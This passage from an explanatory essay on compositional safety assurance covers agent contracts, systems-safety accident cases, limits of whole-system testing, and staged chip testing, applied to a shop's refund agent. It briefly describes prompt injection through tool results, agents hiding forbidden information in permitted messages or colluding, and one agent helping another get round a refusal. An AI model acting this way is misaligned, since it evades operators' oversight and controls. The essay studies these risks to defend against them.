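| Procedures added to the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Contract checker | 90% | 98% |

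With a weaker model, adding the procedures to the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while the checker still blocked 98 percent. The contracts came from the same written procedures that define the right answers in the benchmark, so the result shows how well a checker enforces exact rules that someone has already written. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on 22 models, using instructions hidden in emails and other tool results. The contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. Most of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call, and the rest used only values that were legitimate in themselves.

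*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) requires the agent to attach a proof to each tool call, showing that the call keeps to the contract. A checker runs the call only if the proof is correct. Computer-checked proofs in the paper show that every agent in this arrangement keeps its commitments, under assumptions that don't concern the agent. So, as with the shop's payment rule, the guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but not if the description of what the tools do is wrong. It covers one agent under one contract.

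Other proposals extend what a contract can include. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a class of acceptable outcomes for a task, including declining it or passing it to a person, because a good agent may handle the same request in several ways. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets limits on resources and time, with rules for dividing them when one agent delegates to another. It leaves formal verification of the contracts to future work.

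### From one contract to many

Checking one agent's actions is easier than deriving a guarantee for several agents from their separate contracts. Xiao and colleagues call their formulation only a "first step" towards composing contracts. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents part by part.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out conditions under which one agent can hand work to another. The output must be of a type the receiver accepts, and it must satisfy the receiver's assumptions. The sender's rules must not permit anything the receiver's rules prohibit. If the sender makes an error and recovers, the state it leaves behind must still satisfy the receiver's assumptions. This last condition, which ordinary contracts tend to omit, resembles Rushby's demand that contracts cover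 failure.

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* to design systems so that less has to be proved about them. An agent that can read private mail, read untrusted web pages and send messages may leak secrets if a page contains hidden instructions. They would divide these powers among separate agents, each with a narrow contract, and check everything that passes between them. A leak would then have to cross an interface, where the operator can log, filter or block it.

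They are frank that this is a research programme. Even if every agent satisfies its own contract, the system need not have the property its designers want, and without theorems on when it does, they call modularity "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". Agents might also hide forbidden information in permitted messages, or reassemble a dangerous combination of powers by delegating to one another. The position paper offers neither a composition theorem nor an experiment. It is most convincing where a single interface controls the harm, as the payment tool does in the shop. A wrong answer that misleads a customer has no such gate to pass through. (Which kinds of property carry over from parts to wholes is a large subject of its own.)

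### Adding up error rates

The main objection to contracts for language models is that evaluators cannot guarantee a model's behavior the way they can guarantee the payment tool's. They can prove that the tool, a short program, never makes a payment without checking the ledger, but for the model they have only a success rate on a sample of conversations.

Success rates can still go into contracts. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose separate contracts for checking an agent's plan, checking its surroundings and controlling its actions, each of which holds with a stated probability. One way in which they combine the probabilities is the union bound. If module i fails with probability eᵢ, then

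chance that at least one module fails ≤ e₁ + e₂ + ... + eₙ

The sum counts a conversation twice if two modules fail in it, so it can overstate the chance of failure but never understate it. Unlike the yield product for chips, it doesn't require the failures to be independent. If the shop's retriever misses the right passage in 3 percent of conversations, and the model goes wrong in 1 percent of those where it has the right passage, the shop will handle at least 96 percent of refund requests correctly.

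The union bound weakens quickly as modules are added. Ten dies that are each 95 percent likely to be good have a 60 percent chance of making a good package if they fail independently, but the bound guarantees only 50 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing for four modules that each succeed 75 percent of the time. The bound also weakens as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of error at each step, the bound can't rule out an error in every 100-step task.

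These rates are estimated from samples. If the model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than 1 percent of such cases. Showing a failure rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 such tests. If three modules are each certified at 95 percent confidence, the union bound applies again, and the evaluator can be only 85 percent confident that all three certificates are right.

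Some proposed rules for combining test results don't account for these limits. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) describes machine-readable certificates. Each one records a property, how the evaluator measured it, the result, the test conditions and a cryptographic fingerprint of the module. Software then calculates values for the combined system and blocks its release if they fall short.

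In Zhao's main example, a developer merges 8,000 documents that are 95 percent accurate with 2,000 that are 80 percent accurate, and the software certifies the new library as 92 percent accurate. That is the correct average across the documents, but if customers ask mainly about the 2,000 new ones, fewer than 92 percent of customers may get an accurate document. Another example combines two models by voting, one with a robustness score of 0.8 and the other with 0.6, and Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, the union bound allows a success rate as low as 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4. The paper illustrates its rules on one invented chatbot and does not prove them sound. Its certificate format and automatic release check would be useful with better rules.

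### Outside the tested range

Even a correct sum doesn't help if the rates no longer apply. Suppose the shop adds a supplier's catalogue, and in 30 percent of conversations the model now receives a kind of table that wasn't in its test. Its contract doesn't cover those conversations or show how well the model handles them, so the evaluator has to count them all as possible failures. The guaranteed share of correct refund requests falls from 96 to 66 percent, even if the model handles the tables perfectly well.

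Research on vehicles shows how much operating conditions can affect a neural network's accuracy. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for systems that use neural networks to perceive their surroundings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues used such error rates to build a mathematical model of the network, the steering and the aircraft. They then calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line, given that it had probably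 started on the line, pointing straight ahead.

| Light in two successive periods | Worst-case chance of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

An evaluator who pooled the images would overstate the risk tenfold in good light and badly understate it in the dark. A statistical contract therefore has to assume a particular mixture of inputs as well as a range. The language model's 1 percent error rate, for example, might include a 10 percent rate on questions about guarantees, which made up 5 percent of its test. If a faulty batch of kettles means that every question is about guarantees, the error rate rises to 10 percent, even though all the questions are within the tested range.

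Watson and colleagues prove a rule for joining two periods that takes the mixture of starting positions into account. Each period's contract assumes how likely the different starting positions are. If the mixture of positions at the end of the first period satisfies the second period's assumption, and the error bounds are ε₁ and ε₂, the total error is at most 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂). This bound doesn't require the errors in the two periods to be independent, because ε₂ applies only to journeys that got through the first period safely. If the mixture doesn't satisfy the second period's assumption, the rule gives no bound.

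An evaluator can also use a contract where its assumptions hold and test the whole system everywhere else. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) did this for a simulated emergency brake with radar, laser and camera sensors. The researchers trusted the radar and laser makers' specifications and a figure for the car's braking power, and proved that the software combining the sensors and triggering the brake was correct. This covered the perception system in 35 percent of situations without simulation, so they spent all their testing time on the rest. After eight hours, they could guarantee a safe distance in 94.59 percent of cases, compared with 91.55 percent from testing the whole system for the same time. For a drone, the figures were 99.81 and 99.61 percent. The comparison slightly favours contracts, because the whole-system tests didn't depend on anyone's specifications.

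The brake's assumptions were also easy to check. The laser's specification applied in clear air, and a car can detect rain. For the shop's model, the assumption is that the retrieved passages include the policy that applies. Checking this would require identifying the right policy, which is the task the retriever was needed for. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts in which a small departure from an assumption weakens the guarantee in proportion instead of cancelling it. This requires a measure of how far apart two inputs are in meaning, and they acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable one for language models.

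They add that anyone who updates or replaces the underlying model has to measure the probabilities again. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificates to the task mixture, model versions and arrangement of agents they tested. If the shop changed its language model, it could keep its argument about the $200 limit, which doesn't depend on the model, but it would have to measure the 99 percent figure again.

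## The case that only the whole system can be judged safe

A contract protects the shop only against harms that somebody thought of while writing it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, makes the more basic criticism that no part is safe or unsafe by itself. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property." On this view, a certificate can show that a payment tool meets its specification, but only an examination of the shop's system in its surroundings can show that the tool is safe there.

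### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

A reliable part, meaning one that keeps doing what its specification requires, can still cause a disaster. The European rocket Ariane 5, which used guidance software from Ariane 4, exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. As Leveson recounts in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the main guidance computer received an unexpected input value and shut itself down, and so did the backup. Both computers did what their designers intended. The designers had planned only for random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup makes sense.

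An unreliable part, on the other hand, does not always cause an accident. The ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, had sailed with its bow doors open, but a sister ship had crossed to Zeebrugge with open doors a few years earlier and arrived unharmed. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

*STPA Primer*, a guide to Leveson's method of analyzing hazards, distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail. A component-interaction accident results from a flawed design or from the way parts affect one another, and can happen even when every part works as specified. If a bug made the shop's payment tool pay out $5,000 on one request, that would be a component failure. The $300 refund for the kettle was a component interaction, because the tool correctly approved two payments of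 $150.

Better parts and spare parts prevent component failures, but they do little about interactions between components and can add new ones. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of a reactor in Michigan that partly melted in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

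Leveson's evidence comes from accidents, mostly in industries that already test their parts thoroughly. If component tests prevent most component failures, the remaining accidents will mostly result from interactions between components. The large share of interaction accidents therefore shows that component tests are not enough, but it doesn't show that the tests achieve little.

### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

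NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and controllers never heard from it again. To save money, the project had left out the means of sending data during the descent, so investigators had to work from designs and ground tests. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board. In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board concludes that the descent engines probably shut down too early. It had little doubt about this, but no flight data to confirm it. The probable sequence was as follows:

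1. About 1,500 metres up, while still on its parachute, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The jolt of unfolding set off a false signal, which typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in ground tests.
2. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two. The software stored the result.
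3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for faulty sensors by looking for any that were still signalling. The false signals had long since stopped, so every sensor passed.
4. The software then acted on the stored touchdown and shut off the engines. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

One more line of code, to clear the stored result at 40 metres, would have prevented this. Engineers added it to the next lander.

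| Part | What it probably did | Did it meet its own requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | Unfolded on time | Yes |
| Touchdown sensors | Signalled briefly as the legs unfolded | Yes, and engineers knew of this behaviour |
| Landing software | Stored the false signal and acted on it at 40 metres | Yes by its own specification, no by the requirements for the whole lander |
| Descent engines | Stopped on command | Yes |

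Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, a set of MIT teaching slides, sums up the case as "No single component failed!" That is true of the software only if it is judged against the specification its programmers received. The requirements for the whole lander said that the software must not use the sensor data until shortly before landing, but engineers left that sentence out when they wrote the software specification from those requirements. Neither document mentioned the false signals.

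The missing information was available from a component test on 16 June 1997, when engineers testing a leg saw the false signals. Two weeks later, other engineers reviewed the landing code without knowing about the signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. If the sensor had come with a contract stating that it might signal while the legs unfolded, a reviewer could have noticed the conflict with the landing code on paper. The case is therefore strong evidence against passing each part on its own specification, but weaker evidence against contracts.

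A test of the assembled lander missed the fault too. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing, and no signal reached the software. The engineers corrected the wiring, pushed up on the footpads by hand and saw the right response, but they never repeated the unfolding. Thomas Young, who led a separate inquiry, told Spaceflight Now that the sensors tripped in four of five later tests on a similar lander. JPL's board recommended the rule "test as you fly, and fly as you test." By that rule, the 1998 unfolding was not a valid test of the lander that flew, because the wiring was different.

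### The same view of AI systems

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *The AI Safety Paradox*, an engineer compares an AI model to a bank teller who follows every rule and still helps a fraudster, because the teller sees only one transaction. One agent may refuse to fetch sensitive data, while another provides a way around the refusal by doing a task that looks innocent. The engineer would rely less on perfecting each model and more on limits that the surrounding system enforces, such as quotas and restricted access to data. The piece is opinion and reports no experiments, but the shop's reviewing agent is in the teller's position if it sees one refund at a time.

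Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures among groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three are relations between agents. An evaluator can test whether one agent accepts an invitation to collude, but not whether the invitation will ever come or what the agents would achieve together. (Experiments on teams of agents bear on how often such things happen.)

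It can also be hard to say what the whole system is. If customers send their own AI agents to argue for refunds, the shop has to deal with software that other companies own and change, and it can't assemble all of that software for a test. Leveson's account of the Zeebrugge accident raises the same difficulty, because it includes the design of the harbour and the scheduling of ships.

Leveson's argument establishes that a safety claim is about a system in its surroundings, but it doesn't follow that the evidence has to come from running the whole system. *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, argues that nobody can determine safety by investigating components outside the context of the system. That rules out a certificate based on the component alone, but it still allows the argument about the shop's $200 limit, which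 is based on a description of the whole arrangement.

### How long a test of the whole would take

Testing the whole system is hard to rely on because it takes so long. Butler and Finelli calculated the time required in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written for NASA in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours (10 hours divided by 10⁻⁹), so testers running n copies at once can expect to wait 10¹⁰/n hours for the first failure.

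| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Extrapolating from the improvement after each repair doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell below 0.1 percent after six repairs, and extended the trend to the level a life-critical system needs. On that trend, testers would have to find 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

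Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If an input arrives once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They consider this of little use for flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second.

The shop's system is closer to the exception. Suppose it handles 100,000 refund conversations a year and the shop will accept one wrongful payment every ten years, or one per million conversations. About 3 million independent test conversations without a failure would support that rate with 95 percent confidence. If each takes 20 seconds and the shop runs 1,000 at a time, the test finishes in under 17 hours.

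Checking the results is harder. A program can compare 3 million payments with the ledger, but a person spending a minute on each conversation could need 50,000 hours to find out whether any reply misled a customer. A second language model could read them faster, but if it overlooks one kind of misleading reply, 3 million clean results are no evidence that such replies are absent. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones, which is hard because a fraudster who finds a phrase that works will reuse it and tell others.

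### How many systems there are to test

A second problem for a supplier that wants to approve modules for use in any combination is the number of possible systems. Ten module slots with five versions each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 different systems.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of systems to test by choosing them so that every version of each module appears at least once with every version of every other module. There are 45 pairs of slots with 25 pairs of versions each, or 1,125 pairs to cover. This takes at least 25 systems, because each system covers only one of the 25 pairs of versions for any two slots, and 50 are enough. To build a set of 50, the tester groups the ten slots into five couples. The first 25 systems use the same version number for both slots in a couple, with the numbers chosen to cover every pair of versions from different couples. The other 25 cover the pairs within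 couples.

Testing 50 systems is manageable, but it can miss faults that occur only when three particular versions are combined. For instance, one version of a retriever returns very long passages, one version of a language model ignores the end of a long input, and one version of the instructions puts the refund policy last. Any two of these are harmless with an ordinary version of the third, but when all three are combined, the model ignores the policy. There are 15,000 combinations of three versions, and 50 systems can contain at most 6,000 of them.

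Most developers don't need to test so many systems. The shop runs one, so it can ask whether that system is safe for a stated use, such as refunds on kitchen goods for customers who write in English. The 9,765,625 combinations are a problem for a certificate meant to hold wherever a buyer installs the module. A judgement about one system and one use is much easier to support, but another shop can't simply reuse it.

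### Using hazards to choose the tests

Hazard analysis can reduce the number of tests for that one system by starting from the harm and working backwards. *STPA Handbook* introduces Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of which parts control which others. For each command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the command is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen.

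In the shop, one such command is "pay this refund". If the shop's staff ask when that command would be wrong, they can identify the case of a customer who complains twice about one order. Similar questions about timing reveal the case of two requests that arrive before the ledger records either. Each case becomes a test of the whole system, and the staff would be unlikely to find the second by sampling ordinary conversations.

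The analyst doesn't have to foresee every way a loss could happen. As Dulac and colleagues note, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting all the causes of sinking. A daily cap on total refunds would likewise limit the shop's losses, whatever trick a customer used. Dulac and colleagues also recommend loosening the connections between parts. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and restricts how controllers hand aircraft from one to the next, so there are fewer interactions to examine.

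Hazard analysis still depends on someone checking the answers, as the Mars Polar Lander shows. After NASA lost the lander's sister craft in September 1999, JPL had a team of more than 50 experts analyze how the landing could fail, and they identified a premature touchdown signal as one possibility. The manufacturer described the software's design and testing, which left the team with no concerns. Their final report is dated two days before the landing. The team had found the right hazard, but they accepted a description of the software in place of a test with the false signal.

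### After one module is replaced

*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book, says that accidents often come from safe designs that became unsafe when a later change broke an assumption of the original hazard analysis. Engineers therefore need to record those assumptions where they can find them later. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) says that tests should be rerun after any hardware or software revision unless there is a clear reason not to.

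If the shop replaces its language model, it has to test the new model alone and then check every assumption that the hazard analysis made about the old one. Perhaps the old model sent one refund request at a time, while the new one can send several at once. The argument for the $200 limit doesn't depend on the model, but it does depend on an up-to-date ledger, and the old model's requests may never have tested whether the ledger stays up to date. The shop should therefore rerun its whole-system test with simultaneous requests, along with the tests for every other hazard the new model could contribute to. It can keep an old result if it can explain why the change doesn't affect it. For example, a test showing that only staff accounts can write approvals remains valid as long as the new model has no access to those accounts.

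For the supplier with ten slots, one new version creates 1,953,125 new systems but only 45 new pairs. Five systems can cover those pairs if they all include the new version and each of the other slots holds a different version in each system. For a developer with a single system, the amount of retesting depends on how often the parts change. Ten modules that each change once a month would require 120 rounds of retesting a year. Making all the changes on the same day would reduce that to 12, but if a test then failed, any of the ten changes could be the cause.

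## The case for testing again after each stage of assembly

Chipmakers test the die, the half-built stack, the finished package and the running machine, and the operators of large data centres keep looking for bad chips for years afterwards. Each test removes some faulty units before the next stage. If AI developers adopted the same policy, a module's certificate would only permit it to move on to the next test.

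### Known good and known not bad

At a September 2020 workshop on known good dies, Zoë Conroy of Cisco warned that a die that passes on the tester can still fail in a real system, according to the chip-packaging website 3D InCites. The failure can come from electrical noise, unsteady power, repeated heating and cooling, or interactions with other components.

Robert Patti of NHanced Semiconductors, which makes stacked chips, proposed calling a known good die a "known not bad die". MEPTEC's *Known Not Bad Die Success* (2020), a set of Patti's slides, says this is what a known good die "really is" and is "probably as good as it gets". It adds that probing damages a die, and that this damage can do more harm than assembling the package without probing the die first.

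Patti's name is more accurate. A failed test shows that a die is bad, but a passed test shows only that the tester found no fault under the conditions it applied. Teradyne's *System-Level Test in the AI Era* (August 2026) makes the stronger claim that passing the standard tests no longer guarantees success in the field. Teradyne sells equipment for the additional tests, but figures from data centres support the claim.

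### Testing a half-built stack

*Status Update of IEEE Std P1838* (Marinissen, 2013) lists three times to test a stack of dies: before bonding, when the stack is partly built, and when it is complete. After bonding, engineers can check whether assembly has damaged a die and can test the connections between dies for the first time.

Suppose a manufacturer stacks eight good dies, and each of the seven bonding steps ruins 2 percent of the stacks (the figures are invented). If it tests only at the end, about 13 of every 100 stacks fail, and it loses all of the roughly 105 dies in them. If it tests after every step, it can stop adding dies to a ruined stack, and it loses only about 65. Counting only the savings on dies, the extra tests pay off if each costs less than about 7 percent of the price of a die.

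A tester outside the package can't touch a die in the middle of a stack, so the IEEE 1838 standard specifies test circuitry for each die. According to IEEE SA, its publisher, compliant dies form a path for test signals through the whole stack once the manufacturer stacks them. imec's *A design for test standard for test access in 3D integrated circuits* describes the stacked dies as cooperating so that all of them can connect to the tester. Engineers can then test the circuits inside each die separately from the links between dies. IEEE SA has also authorized an amendment on testing the connections that lead out of the assembly.

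Designers add spare wires, or lanes, to the links between chiplets so that a package can still work if a wire is broken. Jan Vardaman, the packaging analyst, told the 2020 workshop that this redundancy is important because nobody can repair a package with several dies. The test circuitry sends known bits down each wire, and if one is broken, the dies move its signal to a spare. Patti gives high-bandwidth memory as an example of a product with redundant connections. If each wire in a 1,000-wire link has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being broken, about 9.5 percent of links have at least one broken wire. Adding a single spare that can replace any broken wire cuts failures to about 0.5 percent, provided that wires break independently.

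### System-level test

Chips go through final test after packaging, and for many that is the last test before sale. Some manufacturers add a system-level test, in which they mount the chip on a board that imitates a real product and run real software on it. *Exploring the Mysteries of System-Level Test* (Polian, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of booting an operating system and running several demanding applications. If the system crashes, the chip fails the test. The name "system-level test" is slightly misleading, because the testers assume that everything around the chip works and judge only the chip, not the product that a customer will build with it.

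Polian and colleagues divide the failures that only this test finds into three classes. Failures in the first class come from mechanisms that the fault models don't cover. For example, the usual model of a delay fault puts the whole delay in one place, but many transistors along a path through the chip may each be slightly slow. Their delays may add up to an error only at the low voltages that phones use to save power.

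The second class comes from gaps in the generated tests. The software that generates test patterns may give up on a fault at the boundary between circuits with different clocks, even though the fault can do harm in use. Manufacturers also drop patterns that catch few faults, to save tester time and memory. Bernardi, in *Advances in System-Level Test*, measured such a gap in the block of a car chip that communicates with the car's other electronics. The standard tests covered 89.38 percent of the block's 35,966 possible delay faults. System-level programs covered about 540 more, raising the total to 90.89 percent.

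Faults in the third class appear only when parts of the system interact. Several processor cores may compete for the same resource, or software may change the voltage of one region of the chip while another is using it. Polian and colleagues also mention a defective connection that caused errors only when the temperature difference between two modules passed a threshold. Heating the chip evenly would not reveal this defect at any temperature, so the tester has to make one module work much harder than the other while using the connection. This single case does not show how common such defects are.

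Only the third class resembles the composed behaviour that worries AI evaluators. Better die tests could in principle catch failures in the other two, and newer scan tests already catch some of those failures. Engineers can't say how many failures belong to each class, because they can rarely trace a crash back to the error that caused it, which may have occurred millions of clock cycles earlier. The number of chips that fail system-level test is therefore a poor measure of how often working parts fail in combination.

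There is also no accepted measure of how thorough a system-level test is. To calculate fault coverage, engineers would have to simulate billions of clock cycles for every possible fault. The only alternative Polian and colleagues had found was to count the scenarios the test runs. Peter Reichert of Teradyne says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mission-Critical Devices Drive System-Level Test Expansion* that the lack of a measure leaves customers unsure what to include and whether the test is worth running. A system-level test takes from several minutes to more than an hour per chip, compared with tens of seconds on a standard tester.

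### Bad chips in data centres

Some bad chips pass every factory test. The most troublesome cause silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google have defects that manufacturing tests missed, while the industry expects 500 at most. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, with rates from 318 to 1,857 across 11 types of machine and no clear improvement in newer generations. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices, and Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, give the same rate for large operators in general.

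AI training uses so many chips that these faults become routine. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored 35 million processor-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites similar figures from other companies: Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption.

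Mitra and colleagues also show when Google found the defective machines of one widely used type:

| How Google found them | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests in the few days between installation and first use | 12% |
| Tests during service or repair | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

The shares can't be used to rank the methods, because each method could find only the machines that the earlier ones had missed. Still, 88 percent of the machines were already in service when Google found them.

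Meta uses three tools to find bad chips. Fleetscanner tests every machine once every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Ripple runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers all the machines in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for software errors that concentrate on one processor core, without running any tests. Similarly, Google may suspect a core if a machine's operating system has crashed at least five times in 30 days, at three or more different points in the code, with at least 80 percent of the crashes on that core. In over 70 percent of such cases, further tests confirmed that the core was corrupting data.

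Short tests often miss these defects because an error depends on what the chip was doing just before. Vavelidou and colleagues altered ordinary programs so that a server performs an operation twice and compares the results. This method found 39 percent more defective machines than the programs' own checks did on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or confirmed to be defective. Only one of the defective servers they analyzed gave errors when a test ran a single instruction by itself.

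*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding at ByteDance, where artificial stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. (Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, say the GPU maker's own diagnostics catch about 70 percent.) To address this, Zheng's team repeats the exact training steps that went wrong, with the same data, on two groups of GPUs. Healthy groups produce results that match to the last bit, so a mismatch means one group contains a bad GPU.

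Estimates differ on how many of these faults are present from the start. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, engineers believe that about 80 percent are. In Zheng and colleagues' sample, only 25 percent of faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40 percent appeared around a year later. That sample has just 23 GPUs, and a fault that appears late may have been there all along. But error rates usually rose once a GPU had begun to fail, which suggests wear. If so, no test before installation could have caught all of these faults.

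### A staged plan for the shop

The online shop could test its customer-service system in a similar sequence:

| Stage | What the shop does | A fault it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Module tests | Tests each of the six modules alone | The retriever returns the policy for the wrong product |
| Pair tests | Connects two modules and uses recorded messages in place of the rest | The model ignores the end of the retriever's longest passages |
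| Whole-system test | Runs thousands of realistic conversations, many at the same time | The tool pays two refunds before the ledger records either |
| Limited release | Gives the new version a small share of real conversations | Customers describe damage in ways that no tester thought of |
| Monitoring | Repeats fixed tests, compares payments with the ledger, and has staff read a sample of replies | The model's supplier changes it without notice |

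Six modules make 15 pairs, but the shop needs to test only those that exchange something. The language model and the reviewing agent are an important pair. Testers certified the agent using errors they had planted. If those errors were crude and the model's are plausible, the agent will catch fewer in use. A pair test measures how well the agent catches this model's errors.

The whole-system test has to include heavy load, because that may be the only time the system issues a second refund before the ledger records the first. The ledger might record a refund within a hundredth of a second on a quiet afternoon but take two seconds in the week after Christmas, long enough for a customer to click twice. Like the defective connection in the chip, this fault depends on the difference between two quantities, here the time between clicks and the time the ledger takes. Testers would never find it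 by running ten thousand conversations one after another.

A limited release restricts the harm a bad version can do, but it is a weak test. At 100,000 refund conversations a year, a 1 percent share gives the new version about 19 a week. At that rate, the shop would need about three weeks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 20, and three years for a fault that affects one in 1,000. The shop could raise the share in steps, but it still needs the large simulated test for rare faults.

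The shop also needs a rule for when to stop the release, based on a sensible comparison. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, describes updating the basic software of many machines, one zone at a time. After six days, the update stopped automatically because the share of machines that had restarted badly in one zone crossed a threshold. The update was not to blame, because those machines had already been stuck for hours. Vashishtha's team changed the check to leave out machines that were unhealthy beforehand. In the shop, a batch of faulty kettles could raise refunds just as a new model goes live. Comparing the new version with the old one over the same days can allow for this.

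If monitoring shows a fault, the shop withdraws the suspected module. It should normally restore the whole previous combination, because it may never have tested the old module with the newer versions of the others. If no earlier combination is safe, staff can handle refunds by hand. They then serve as a spare lane, though they are slower and the shop can't recover money it has already paid out.

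### The cost of each extra stage

Each stage of testing takes time and money, and chipmakers do skip some. Polian and colleagues note that some manufacturers run system-level tests on every chip only while a production process is new, and then test samples. Others use earlier measurements to choose which chips need system-level tests. In one study of 230,000 dies, this selection cut test costs by up to 7 percent for a production lot. Cheaper equipment also helps offset the long test time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Future Of Fault Coverage In Chips*, Davette Berry of the equipment maker Advantest says system-level equipment costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as standard testers for each chip under test.

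An extra test stage is worth its cost only if it catches faults that the other stages would miss. Mitra and colleagues complain that chip vendors and data-centre operators sometimes run tests that are too similar. An AI developer would make the same mistake by running the same test questions on the model, each pair of modules and the whole system. To save money, the developer should cut these repeated tests before cutting a stage that creates new test conditions.

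It is harder to know when to stop testing. Mitra and colleagues often saw a set of system-level tests find fewer and fewer bad chips, so the set looked nearly complete, until further tests found many more. A month without new faults at the shop might mean only that its tests have found all the faults they can.

### Tracing a late failure

A late test can show that something is wrong without showing which part is at fault. Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) describes how the software company spent more than a year investigating a decryption error caused by a single processor instruction that sometimes gave the wrong answer on one rented machine. Google sends fewer than 10 percent of its defective chips back to their makers for analysis, and in 36 percent of those cases the maker can't reproduce the fault. Closer observation may even hide a fault. When Zheng and colleagues added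 detailed monitoring to two faulty GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell.

Testing after each stage makes faults easier to trace because each stage adds a limited number of possible causes. If a stack passes with four dies and fails with five, engineers first examine the fifth die, its connections and any damage from the last bonding step. *A DfT Architecture for 3D-SICs Based on a Standardizable Die Wrapper* lists "first-order fault diagnosis" as one benefit of testing dies and links as separate units. To find a faulty machine in a large cluster, Meta repeats a short piece of training on smaller and smaller groups of machines. Halving the group each time would isolate one machine among 16,000 in 14 rounds, but only if the error reappears whenever the faulty machine is in the group, and it often doesn't.

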